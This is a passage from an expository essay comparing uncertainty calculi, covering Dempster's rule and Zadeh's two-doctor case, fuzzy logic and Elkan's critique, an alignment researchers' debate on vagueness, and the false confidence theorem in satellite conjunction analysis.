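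Carr shows that having a credence of 1/2 isn't the same as claiming to know the coin's chance. The argument about weights is less convincing, because it assumes that the agent has a precise credence about what its evidence supports. DiGiovanni denies this, and thinks the edges of a belief are vague in a way that no formal model captures perfectly. On that view, the ends of the interval are somewhat arbitrary, but an interval involves less arbitrariness than a single number. The arbitrariness also matters less, because moving the upper end from 0.8 to 0.80001 affects only decisions that depend on probabilities very close to 0.8, whereas a single number ranks every pair of options.

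The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent may decline to compare how likely two possibilities are. A single probability distribution can't represent an agent that declines, even if we add a second distribution over probabilities.

### Dempster's rule of combination

Belief functions can represent such an agent, and they come with their own rule for pooling evidence. Dempster's rule starts with two belief functions based on independent evidence and works as follows:

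1. Pair each set that has mass in the first belief function with each set that has mass in the second.
2. Multiply the two masses, and give the product to the outcomes that the two sets have in common.
3. Add up the products for pairs with no outcome in common. This total, K, is called the conflict.
4. Discard the conflict and divide the other products by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

In symbols, for any set C that is not empty,

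m(C) = (the sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs A, B whose overlap is C) / (1 − K).

Suppose John says the president is between 60 and 70 years old, and there is a 0.2 chance that he made it up. A second witness, Mary, says the president is under 50, and there is a 0.5 chance that she made it up.

| | Mary knows (0.5) | Mary made it up (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **John knows (0.8)** | impossible: 0.4 | 60 to 70: 0.4 |
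| **John made it up (0.2)** | under 50: 0.1 | any age: 0.1 |

The conflict is 0.4, so the remaining masses are divided by 0.6. This gives 2/3 to "60 to 70", 1/6 to "under 50" and 1/6 to the set of all ages. Mary's report lowers the belief that John is right from 0.8 to 0.67.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets the resulting belief in a claim as the probability that the evidence proves it, given that the pieces of evidence don't contradict each other. Discarding the conflict makes sense here because the president has only one age, so John and Mary can't both know what they say. But Pearl doubts that people usually want a probability of proof. An engineer testing a circuit, for example, wants to know how probable it is that a component is faulty, not how probable it is that the evidence leaves no other explanation.

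Independence is also a stronger condition than it seems. Walley points out that learning what Mary reported, and whether she was right, must not affect one's belief that John was right, so it isn't enough that the two have never met. If their reports agreed in many unlikely details, learning that hers was correct would certainly make his more credible, and the rule would not apply.

### Zadeh's two doctors

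In 1979 Zadeh described a case that critics still cite against Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to a concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give any weight, and the product of those weights is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products count as conflict, so K is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

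The case is a strange objection to belief functions because nothing in it is non-additive. Both doctors put all their mass on single diagnoses, so their opinions are ordinary probability distributions. Multiplying the two probabilities of each disease and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the same answer. A Bayesian would do this if the three diseases were equally probable at first and the doctors' findings were independent given the disease. If the initial probabilities were unequal, the Bayesian would also divide each product by the disease's initial probability, but the tumour would still be certain because the products for meningitis and concussion are both 0.

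Zadeh himself objected to the rescaling. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, he and Ralescu call it questionable, particularly for probability distributions, and propose a test that two sources must pass before anyone combines them. The doctors fail this test because one gives weight to meningitis and the other gives no weight to any set that includes it. Yen, in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied that the restriction comes from how Zadeh models the masses, and that Dempster's rule still applies in a different model. Smets's version of the theory leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set instead of discarding it, so a user would see that 0.9999 of the mass was on an impossibility.

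The answer is odd mainly because each doctor gives one diagnosis zero probability. The first rules out a concussion, and the second rules out meningitis. If both doctors are infallible, the patient must have a tumour, because no other diagnosis is left. But few people believe that two doctors who disagree so completely are both infallible. R Project's *Zadeh Example* cites Rolf Haenni's argument that the modelling is at fault, not the rule, and works out what follows from assuming only that at least one doctor is right. The table compares this with two other ways of adding some doubt.

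| Assumption | Tumour |
|---|---|
| Both doctors are right | certain |
| Each doctor moves 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the one originally ruled out | probability 0.048 |
| Each doctor has a 10% chance of knowing nothing | belief 0.010, plausibility 0.063 |
| At least one doctor is right | belief 0.0001, plausibility 0.02 |

If each doctor gives a tenth of a percentage point to the disease they had ruled out, the combined probability of a tumour falls from 100% to about 5%. Belief functions have a small practical advantage here, because one can put 10% of each doctor's mass on the set of all three diseases without deciding how to divide it among them.

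Some later critics are less persuasive. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han built the example as an electrical circuit. Each of two sub-circuits sent 0.9 of its current through its own light and 0.1 through a third light that they shared. With both switched on, the lights' shares of the total current were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. They conclude that nature averages the sources and doesn't follow Dempster's rule. But currents that flow into the same light add up, so the circuit was bound to produce an average. The circuit also contains no unknown fact that the two sources could be right or wrong about.

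*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) offers the case as a reason for reliable AI to use possibility theory. It gives the tumour a possibility and a necessity of 0.01 each. The standard definitions rule this out, because an event with necessity above 0 must have possibility 1. The paper also avoids the paradox by assessing each doctor's opinion separately instead of combining them.

### A ball that is not yellow

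Updating on a known fact is a special case of Dempster's rule, in which the second belief function puts all its mass on that fact. In Ellsberg's urn, 1/3 of the mass is on {red} and 2/3 is on {black, yellow}. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, so the second belief function puts a mass of 1 on {red, black}. Its overlap with {red} is {red}, which keeps the 1/3, and its overlap with {black, yellow} is {black}, which gets the 2/3. Neither overlap is empty, so there is no conflict, and the probabilities of red and black are now exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

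Updating the credal set gives a different answer. If b is the probability of black, each distribution in the set gives

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

The probability of red can now be anywhere from 1/3, when b is 2/3, to 1, when b is 0.

Which answer is right depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose someone draws a ball, looks at it and, when asked whether it is yellow, truthfully says no. The ball must be red if the urn has no black balls, and red has a probability of 1/3 if it has sixty. The agent doesn't know how many black balls there are, so the interval from 1/3 to 1 is correct. Now suppose someone has inspected the urn beforehand and tells the agent that it contains no yellow balls. Then the sixty non-red balls are all black, and red has a probability of exactly 1/3, as Dempster's rule gives. The credal set also gives 1/3 if the agent updates it on the contents of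 the urn instead of the colour of the ball.

In general, Dempster's rule works only if the news is irrelevant to which set in the original belief function contains the truth. News about the contents of the urn meets this condition, because the chance of drawing one of the sixty other balls is still 2/3. News about the drawn ball doesn't, because it makes red more probable if there are any yellow balls. Gong and Meng describe the difference between the two rules in terms of plausibility. Dempster's rule divides the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B, whereas the other rule takes the highest value of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the urn, the highest probability of "not yellow" is 1, which is possible only if there are no yellow balls.

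The same mistake occurs in a well-known puzzle that Gong and Meng discuss. Three prisoners, A, B and C, are awaiting execution, but one, chosen at random, will be spared. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard says B. If A is the one spared, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Updating every distribution consistent with these facts gives A a chance of survival between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if the guard would always name B when there was a choice. If the guard chose by tossing a fair coin, A's chance would stay at 1/3.

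Walley shows that Dempster's rule can expose an agent to a sure loss. A device produces a number from 1 to 10,000. With probability 0.99 it picks the number uniformly at random, and with probability 0.01 it uses an unknown method. Suppose the number is 4,217. The probability that the device used the uniform method and produced 4,217 is 0.99/10,000. Dempster's rule compares this with the whole 0.01, as though the unknown method were certain to produce 4,217, so the probability of the uniform method falls from 0.99 to less than 0.01. The same would happen with any other number. A bookmaker could therefore sell the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the device used the uniform method, charge 99 cents for it, and buy it back for about one cent once the number appeared. Updating every distribution prevents this loss, but the agent's probability for the uniform method then widens from exactly 0.99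 to the range from 0.0098 to 1.

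## Are degrees of truth a rival to degrees of belief?

Unlike the other calculi, fuzzy logic grades how true vague statements are, not how confident anyone is in them. The Earth's radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles, so "the Earth is a sphere" isn't exactly right, but it is much closer to the truth than "the Earth is flat". Fuzzy logic gives the first statement a degree of truth, such as 0.9, that doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about the planet.

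The forum post *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* points out that someone who calls the Leaning Tower of Pisa extremely short doesn't mean they are extremely sure it is short.

Write t(A) for the degree of truth of A. The standard rules for compound sentences are:

- t(A and B) = min(t(A), t(B)), so "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two.
- t(A or B) = max(t(A), t(B)), so "A or B" is as true as the more true of the two.
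- t(not A) = 1 − t(A).

If "Carles is tall" has a degree of truth of 0.6 and "Chris is rich" has a degree of 0.8, then "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" has a degree of 0.6. In *Fuzzy Logic*, Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera call this truth-functionality, which means that the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole, as they do in classical logic. "Carles is tall and not tall" has a degree of 0.4, which sounds odd, but people say "he is and he isn't" about borderline cases.

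### Why the rules fail for belief

Suppose an agent uses the same rules for its confidence about one toss of a fair coin. It gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, so the rules also make it give 0.5 to "heads and tails", which is impossible, and only 0.5 to "heads or tails", which is certain.

In 1994 the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a critique of fuzzy logic by the computer scientist Charles Elkan, with more than a dozen replies from specialists. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, points out that no other rule for "and" would work either. The probabilities of A and B only confine the probability of "A and B" to a range:

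max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If claims A and B each have probability 1/2, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Fuzzy logic's min rule for "and" gives only the upper limit, 1/2. Cox's rule for "and" avoids this problem by using the plausibility of A given B.

Two of the replies draw different lessons from this failure. De Silva and Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed and nobody knows whether he survived. If fuzzy logic gives "John Doe is alive" 0.5, it also gives "John Doe is both dead and alive" 0.5. They conclude, citing Cox, that a program must use probability if it is to reason as people do. But the non-additive calculi don't obey the fuzzy rules either. In Ellsberg's urn, "black", "yellow" and "green" all have a degree of belief of 0, yet "black or yellow" has 2/3 and "black or green" has 0, so belief in the parts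 doesn't determine belief in the whole. Dubois, Prade and Smets point out that when claims are either true or false, the grades of the parts can always determine the grade of the whole only if every grade is 0 or 1. They add that possibility measures keep the fuzzy rule for "or" but lose the one for "and". The John Doe example therefore counts against using fuzzy logic for belief, but not against using possibility measures or belief functions.

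Elkan's own example is less convincing. He defines a watermelon as red inside and green outside. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Min then gives 0.5 to "red inside and green outside". Elkan thinks the answer should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets reply that no probability could be higher, since a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. They are right about the numbers as given. But Elkan seems to mean that a green rind should raise the 0.5 for a red inside before anyone combines the two, and a rule for "and" alone can't do that.

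### Elkan's collapse argument

Elkan also argues that fuzzy logic fails on its own ground. In a 1993 conference paper, also called *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, he added a fourth rule, that logically equivalent sentences have the same degree of truth, and claimed that fuzzy logic then collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. The argument uses two ways to write "if A then B", which are equivalent in classical logic:

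- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

Let A have degree 0.2 and B degree 0.4. The first sentence then has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, and the second has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. Their degrees differ whenever A is less true than B and B is at most 0.5, because the first is then 1 − t(A) and the second is 1 − t(B). Swapping A and B, or replacing either with its negation, rules out the other cases in the same way. So the fourth rule can hold only if, for any two sentences, t(B) equals t(A) or 1 − t(A). Some sentences are plainly false and have degree 0, so every sentence must have degree 0 or 1.

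The mathematics is correct, but fuzzy logicians reject the fourth rule if "logically equivalent" means equivalent in classical logic. According to Dubois, Prade and Smets, no author in the field had ever seriously considered that version of the rule. The first three rules preserve some classical equivalences, such as that between "A and A" and A, but not the law of excluded middle. If t(B) is 0.4, "B or not B" has degree 0.6 instead of 1. Elkan's second sentence contains this law, because it can be rearranged, by steps that fuzzy logic allows, into "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". The collapse therefore comes from assuming the law of excluded middle, which Colyvan said Cox's theorem presupposes.

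Elkan replied that a programmer might use the equivalence without noticing, for example when merging a chain of rules into one to save time. The usual merger turns "if A, then if B then C" into "if A and B, then C". This is harmless when "if A then B" means "not A or B", because both versions then have degree max(1 − t(A), 1 − t(B), t(C)). Other mergers can change the degree, so anyone who uses fuzzy logic has to stop treating classically equivalent formulas as interchangeable, which is inconvenient but far from a contradiction.

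### Why fuzzy controllers worked

By 1994 fuzzy logic was in the image stabiliser of a Matsushita camcorder and the automatic transmission of the Honda Accord. A fuzzy controller applies several rules at once and blends their conclusions. Suppose a fan's sensors show a room that is hot to degree 0.7 and humid to degree 0.4:

| Rule | How well it fits | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|
| If hot and humid, run fast | min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 | 100% |
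| If hot and not humid, run at medium speed | min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6 | 60% |
| If not hot, run slowly | 0.3 | 20% |

The controller takes the average of the three speeds, weighted by how well each rule fits:

(0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 20) / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 63%.

According to Encyclopedia.com's *Fuzzy Logic*, this method is popular because blending makes the machine behave smoothly and because people can read the rules and improve them by trial and error. Neither reason concerns uncertainty. The sensors have already measured the temperature and humidity, and the weights represent only how closely the room matches each description.

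Elkan credits the success of fuzzy controllers to their simplicity. They usually had fewer than a hundred rules, often fewer than twenty. No rule used another rule's conclusion, so errors couldn't build up along a chain. Engineers also tuned the numbers until the machine worked, which could make up for a poor definition of "and". Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, objected that fuzzy logic is the reason so few rules are enough, since a word like "hot" covers a wide range of temperatures. That seems right for a simple device like a fan, but Elkan notes that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for many other approximation methods.

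Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. His critics named several, including Cadiag-2, a program for medical diagnosis, but the papers Elkan could find on it described clinical trials. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects the sharp line between controllers and expert systems, but agrees that fuzzy logicians still have to show why their logic suits vagueness and uncertainty.

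Ebrahim Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy control, was indifferent to the question. Working controllers don't prove fuzzy logic correct, he wrote, just as working circuits don't prove Boole right about the laws of thought. Successful programs don't prove other calculi correct either. Chandrasekaran recalls an experiment in which two researchers made the certainty factors in MYCIN much coarser, and the program solved the same cases as well as before. Its medical knowledge was good enough that fine differences between the numbers hardly mattered.

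### The debate among alignment researchers

The dispute came up again thirty years later, among people who study how to make AI systems reliable. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) accepts that probability works well when exactly one of a list of hypotheses is exactly true, but argues that most useful claims aren't exactly true or exactly false. "There's a shop 500 metres from my house" is approximately true, and "there's water in the fridge" is true in a useless sense if the only water is in the cells of an aubergine. Ngo therefore wants truth values between true and false, but he doesn't endorse the rules of fuzzy logic.

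John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replied that a single number leaves out what matters in each case. For the shop, that is the size of the error, which is a distance in metres and not a degree of truth. For the fridge, it is the meaning the speaker intended. Wentworth would represent that meaning by a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent never observes directly. The agent would then use ordinary probability to infer the meaning from the words, the setting and the speaker's later remarks.

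Ngo objected that there may be no intended meaning to discover. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered whether that includes a future in which people have engineered themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. Then nothing the friend had in mind determines whether the claim covers those cases. Wentworth accepts that some uncertainty about the variable could remain even for an agent that knew every physical fact, and sees no problem with this. The temperature in a statistical model of a gas is similar, because the speeds of all the particles determine it very closely but not exactly.

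This is mathematically consistent, but it weakens the case for using probability here. A bet on whether uploading "really" counts as extinction would never pay out, and there would be no truth to score a forecast against. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments therefore don't apply directly to such a variable, though they do apply if the question becomes how the friend would answer when asked.

### Testing the sphere example

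About a year after the original post, Ngo argued that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" by giving it a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. By definition, every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. A claim is never more probable than anything it entails, so "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre" must have a probability of at least 0.8. But the Earth has mountains, so this second claim is plainly false.

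The argument needs "sphere" to keep one meaning throughout, whereas the point of a latent variable is that the meaning can vary. Suppose there are two possible readings, and "equally far" always means exactly equally far:

| Reading of "sphere" | Probability of the reading | The Earth is a sphere | All points on any sphere are equally far from its centre | All points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre |
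|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.15 | false | true | false |
| to within 1% | 0.85 | true | false | false |

"The Earth is a sphere" now has probability 0.85, and the claim that all points on its surface are equally far from its center has probability 0. These are consistent because the definition connecting them holds only on the exact reading of "sphere", so it has probability 0.15 instead of 1. Someone who also reads "equally far" loosely can keep the definition, but the conclusion then means only that the distances are roughly equal, which is true.

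Fuzzy logic needs the same repair. For gradual statements such as "the taller you are, the heavier you are", Dubois, Prade and Smets count "if A then B" as fully true only when B is at least as true as A. If "the Earth is a sphere" is true to degree 0.9 and the definition is fully true of the Earth, then the claim about equal distances must also be true to at least degree 0.9. To avoid this, a fuzzy logician has to deny that the definition is fully true of the Earth, much as Wentworth would. The example is therefore a reason not to apply exact definitions to things that only roughly meet them, but it doesn't favour degrees of truth over probability.

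### Demski's defence, and Ngo's second thoughts

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction, for a different reason. An agent that can reason about its own beliefs can form the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Giving it the value 1/2 solves this, because 1/2 equals 1 − 1/2. But if the only values are 0, 1/2 and 1, the sentence "this sentence is either false or half true" causes a new problem. It is true if its value is 0 or 1/2, and false if its value is 1.

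Demski's solution, taken from Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, allows every truth value from 0 to 1 and requires that small changes in a sentence's truth never cause a jump in the truth of other sentences about it. Every self-referential sentence that meets this requirement has at least one consistent value, since a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal. The drawback is that no one can express exactly "completely true", because any sentence that is fully true of the value 1 must be almost fully true of values just below it. Wentworth agreed that self-reference needs something like fuzzy truth values, though he expected the result to look basically Bayesian, and Demski agreed with that too. Self-reference may be the best reason for degrees of truth, but it gives little help with ordinary claims such as that a person is tall or a planet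 is round.

Ngo later judged fuzzy truth more harshly than the original post might suggest, writing that most formal accounts of it "seem pretty useless" and that it had been a mistake to begin with them. Ngo's main point was that people should reason in terms of models. Within a spherical model of the Earth, it is simply true that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre. But the model fits the Earth only to a degree, well enough for much of astronomy but not for finding a ski slope.

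Demski doubts that this avoids propositions, since one can write any formal model as a list of them. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggests measuring a model's truth by how much random error one must add to its predictions to best fit the facts. For the spherical Earth, this would be an error of several kilometres in the radius. That seems more useful than a bare 0.9, and it is also an ordinary probability model. Ngo's point about models is good, but someone who accepts it can still use probability to express how far off each model is.

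### Probability over degrees of truth

An agent can also use both kinds of degree. Suppose it thinks a stranger is equally likely to be 175 cm or 190 cm tall, and "tall" applies to these heights to degrees 0.4 and 1. The expected degree of truth of "the stranger is tall" is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

The agent's beliefs about the stranger's height are still additive, so this mixture doesn't conflict with probabilism about the facts. The expected degrees behave much like probabilities, in that "tall" has 0.7 and "not tall" has 0.3, which add up to 1. But "tall and not tall" has 0.2 rather than 0, because the fuzzy rule gives it 0.4 if the stranger is 175 cm. Keeping only the 0.7 is also a mistake, because an agent who knew the stranger's exact height would have the same figure if the stranger was tall to degree 0.7, yet only the uncertain agent could learn more by measuring.

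The 0.4 still needs an interpretation. Elkan suggests that the degree to which 1.80 m is tall might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall, which we could check by asking them. This reading also explains where min comes from and where it goes wrong. Suppose people differ about where "tall" begins, but each applies one cut-off to everyone. If 60% would call Ann tall and 40% would call Bob tall, then Ann is taller, and everyone who calls Bob tall also calls Ann tall. So 40% would call both of them tall, which matches min. But nobody would accept "Bob is tall and Ann isn't", whereas the fuzzy rules give it min(0.4, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4. Even for vague words, then, the degrees of truth of the parts don't always determine the degree of truth of the whole.

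### When an instruction is vague

An AI agent told to "delete the old log files" may know the age of every file and still not know which ones to delete. Saying that "this file is old" is true to degree 0.5 doesn't settle this, because the agent must either delete the file or keep it. To decide, it needs to estimate where the user would draw the line and how bad each mistake would be. It can delete a five-year-old log and keep yesterday's on any reading of "old", but it should leave the files in between alone or ask about them, since deletion is hard to undo.

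Commenters on Ngo's post disagree about how much vagueness asking can remove. One, localdeity, recommends replacing vague words with more precise ones until the remaining vagueness affects no important decision. Demski answers that the new words will be somewhat vague too, and that the speaker may not have the information to resolve them. Both can be right. For example, "older than six months" leaves open whether to count from a file's creation or its last change, but this matters only if some file is older than six months by one measure and not by the other.

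Some requests are matters of degree. A user who wants a "reasonably priced" hotel probably has no exact limit, and likes a hotel a little less as its price goes up. A curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the price rises describes this better than a cut-off does. In fuzzy logic, the curve gives the degree to which each price is reasonable, but the agent can equally treat it as part of the user's utility function and maximise expected utility as usual.

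Ngo's extinction example matters most when the user has never thought about the case. If "old" has no settled meaning for a log that an auditor might want next year, the agent won't find an intended cut-off in the user's past messages. Ngo adds that people may answer differently depending on how they are asked. The user's reply is then partly a new decision, and an agent that words its question to get a quick yes has partly made that decision itself.

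## Can probabilities make weak data look reassuring?

An agent with a clear instruction, such as "move the satellite if something is about to hit it", may still have only poor measurements to go on. Satellite operators infer orbits from radar and other tracking data, then calculate the probability of a collision when two objects are due to pass close to each other. Past a certain point, worse tracking makes this probability smaller. Aerospace researchers call this effect probability dilution, and several have proposed fixes. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) traces the effect to additivity itself.

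### Worse tracking, lower risk

Balch and colleagues treat the satellites as spheres and look at the plane at right angles to their relative motion. Let R be the satellites' combined radius, so that they collide if they pass within R of each other. The tracking data give an estimated relative position, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ in each direction. The usual calculation turns this round and treats the true position as normally distributed about the estimate. A Bayesian gets the same result from a prior that is flat over the whole plane. The probability of a collision is then the share of this distribution that lies in a disc of radius R. If the estimated miss distance is zero, that share is

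1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

When σ is ten times R, the calculated collision probability is at most about 0.5%. The operator will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe whatever the data show, even if they are about to collide. Errors of this size are normal, because satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

| Position error σ | Collision probability, estimated miss distance 0 | Collision probability, estimated miss distance 5R |
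|---|---|---|
| 1.6 R | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3.5 R | 4% | 1.5% |
| 20 R | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 160 R | 0.002% | 0.002% |

As σ grows, the distribution spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size. If the estimate puts the satellites well apart, the probability rises at first, because more of the distribution reaches the disc. Further growth in σ lowers the probability, because the distribution over the disc gets thinner. In the last two rows, the estimate makes almost no difference to the probability.

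The same arithmetic would be right if the orbit itself were random. If two satellites were certain to collide and one fired a faulty thruster in a random direction, a harder push would give it a better chance of avoiding the collision. But recalculating an orbit from worse data doesn't move either satellite, so it doesn't make them any safer.

Operators know that they can't take these probabilities at face value. CARA, a NASA group, treats any probability above 0.044% as high risk. For a head-on collision, the chance of missing the danger is roughly this threshold divided by the highest probability that σ allows. When σ is 10R, that is 0.044/0.5, or about 9%, and Balch and colleagues calculate that the threshold flags 91.2% of head-on collisions. At 20R it flags 64.8%. Above about 33.7R it flags none, because no estimate can reach the threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of five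 metres, 33.7R is about 170 metres.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that the problem isn't peculiar to satellites. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity θ, provided the distribution has a density with a finite peak. Choose any true value of θ and any two numbers α and p strictly between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A such that

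- θ is not in A, so the claim "θ is in A" is false, and
- with probability at least p, the data will make the method give A a probability of at least 1 − α.

The proof starts with a number η large enough that the peak of the density stays below it with probability at least p. Let B be a region around the true value with volume α/η. Whenever the peak is below η, the probability of B is at most η × α/η = α. By additivity, everything outside B then has a probability of at least 1 − α, even though the true value is inside B.

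Suppose a measurement x has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and a method reports a normal distribution centred on x with the same standard deviation. The density of that distribution never exceeds 0.4, so any interval of width 0.1 gets at most 4% probability. If the true value is 3, the false claim that it lies outside the interval from 2.95 to 3.05 therefore gets at least 96% probability, whatever the value of x. More data would raise the peak of the density, but the same problem would then arise with a narrower interval.

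The theorem proves only that such claims exist. There may never be a reason to ask whether θ lies outside a particular tiny interval, and Balch and colleagues accept that one has to check in each application whether the affected claims matter. They matter for satellites because the small region there is the collision disc, whose size depends on the satellites and isn't chosen to produce a counterexample.

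### Is false confidence a fault?

A Bayesian can compare the theorem to a lottery. Before the draw, everyone should be almost certain that any given ticket will lose. That belief is reasonable even though it is false for the winning ticket. Balch and colleagues would answer that a lottery draw is random, whereas the satellites are either on a collision course or not, and only the data vary.

The two sides are counting different things. Suppose the true relative positions are spread evenly over the plane, out to a few kilometres, which is roughly what a flat prior assumes. Then about 0.5% of passes with an estimated miss distance of zero and a σ of 10R end in a collision, so the Bayesian figure is correct. But every one of those collisions also came with 99.5% confidence in safety. The 0.5% figure helps an operator decide whether to move this satellite, while the high confidence before each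 collision matters to someone who wants to know how many collisions a procedure will miss.

Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that false confidence is no concern when there is a genuine prior. The complaint applies to default priors, which people use when they have no real prior information. A better default may not help. Martin simulated sets of ten draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 10. A Bayesian analysis with a prior designed for this ratio often gave a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the ratio is at most 9. But this case is hard for any method. A ratio above 9 requires the mean to lie between 0 and a ninth of a standard deviation, and ten draws determine the mean only to within about a third of a standard deviation.

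Another reply is that an agent should act on small probabilities when the stakes are high. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, the agent should move whenever the probability of collision exceeds 0.1%. Balch and colleagues object that the share of collisions a fixed threshold catches varies greatly with the quality of the data, as the NASA figures show. With a threshold of 0.1%, the agent would never move once σ passed about 22R.

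Their own rule is to draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, extending four standard deviations in every direction, and to manoeuvre if the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the satellites' combined radius. If the errors are normal and unbiased, this rule misses at most 0.227% of impending collisions.

But it can produce many false alarms. In the two-dimensional version, with σ at 170 metres and a combined radius of five metres, catching 99.8% of collisions means reacting to every estimated miss distance below about 600 metres. If the true positions are again spread evenly over the plane, this rule gives roughly 14,000 alarms for each real collision. Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more tracking data before moving the satellite, when there is time, and a Bayesian who had weighed the consequences would probably do the same.

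The affected claims aren't all contrived. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives an example that someone might meet in practice. A straight line, 0.3 + 0.1x, crosses zero at x = −3. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 noisy points each, a standard Bayesian analysis tended to give a high probability to the false claim that the crossing is above −1. Martin conjectures that the problem usually comes from non-linear functions of the unknowns, such as the ratio of intercept to slope in this example, but nobody has a general test for which claims are affected. Someone analysing one data set can check the one claim they care about, but someone writing software for other people can't check every claim its users might ask about.

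The forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* suggests that false confidence may be the central error in a well-known Bayesian argument that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. This is unconvincing because the theorem is about probability densities over continuous quantities, while the argument about the leak compares two hypotheses.

### Would a different distribution help?

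Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation misleads, but think that another kind of probability distribution, a confidence distribution, avoids the problem. It gives the correct error rate for claims of the form "the distance is at most d". The confidence in a collision is the chance that two satellites exactly R apart would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the one observed.

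They simulated 100,000 estimates at each of several noise levels, with R = 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so that the satellites only just collide. The average Bayesian probability of safety rose with the noise. The confidence distribution wrongly assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only about 5% of the data sets. In one example, with an estimated distance of 5 and a σ of 2.5, the 90% interval for the distance was 2.01 to 9.57 with the Bayesian method and 0 to 8.63 with the confidence distribution. Only the second interval contained the true distance, but the simulation is much better evidence than this one example, since a sound 90% interval can miss one time in ten.

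The theorem applies to confidence distributions too. In an example from Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, the true distance is 2, but the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that it is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. Martin and colleagues concede that satellite operators don't need to ask such questions, and that the method is workable for the one they do ask. But they argue that we should be able to use a distribution to answer every question about the unknown quantity, and that we can't with this one.

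Its answer to the operators' question can also be strange when read as a degree of belief. If the estimated miss distance is exactly zero, the formula assigns 100% confidence to a collision, however poor the tracking. The Bayesian answer at a σ of 10R was 0.5%, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that the data are almost worthless.

### Possibilistic inferential models

Martin's remedy is to keep the error rates and give up additivity. An inferential model is a rule that turns data into degrees of belief about an unknown quantity, and the possibilistic kind uses a possibility measure. The construction has two steps:

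1. Rank the candidate values of θ by relative likelihood, L(x, θ). This is the probability (or density) of the data x if θ is the true value, divided by the highest figure that any candidate achieves.
2. For each θ, work out how often data generated by θ would fit it no better than the actual data do.

The result is called the contour function:

π(θ) = the probability, if θ is true, that L(X, θ) ≤ L(x, θ),

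where X stands for a fresh set of data. Statisticians will recognise a p-value for each candidate. The possibility of a claim is the highest contour among the values that make it true. The degree of belief in the claim, which is its necessity, is 1 minus the highest contour among the values that make it false.

These beliefs satisfy a condition called validity, which means that for every false claim and every α, the chance that the data give the claim a belief above 1 − α is at most α. A claim gets such a belief only if every value that contradicts it has a contour below α. When the claim is false, the true value is one of those values, and its contour falls below α with probability at most α. This argument covers all false claims at once, including any that somebody picks after seeing the data. Dropping additivity isn't enough to guarantee validity, because a belief function that is almost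 additive has almost the same problem as a probability.

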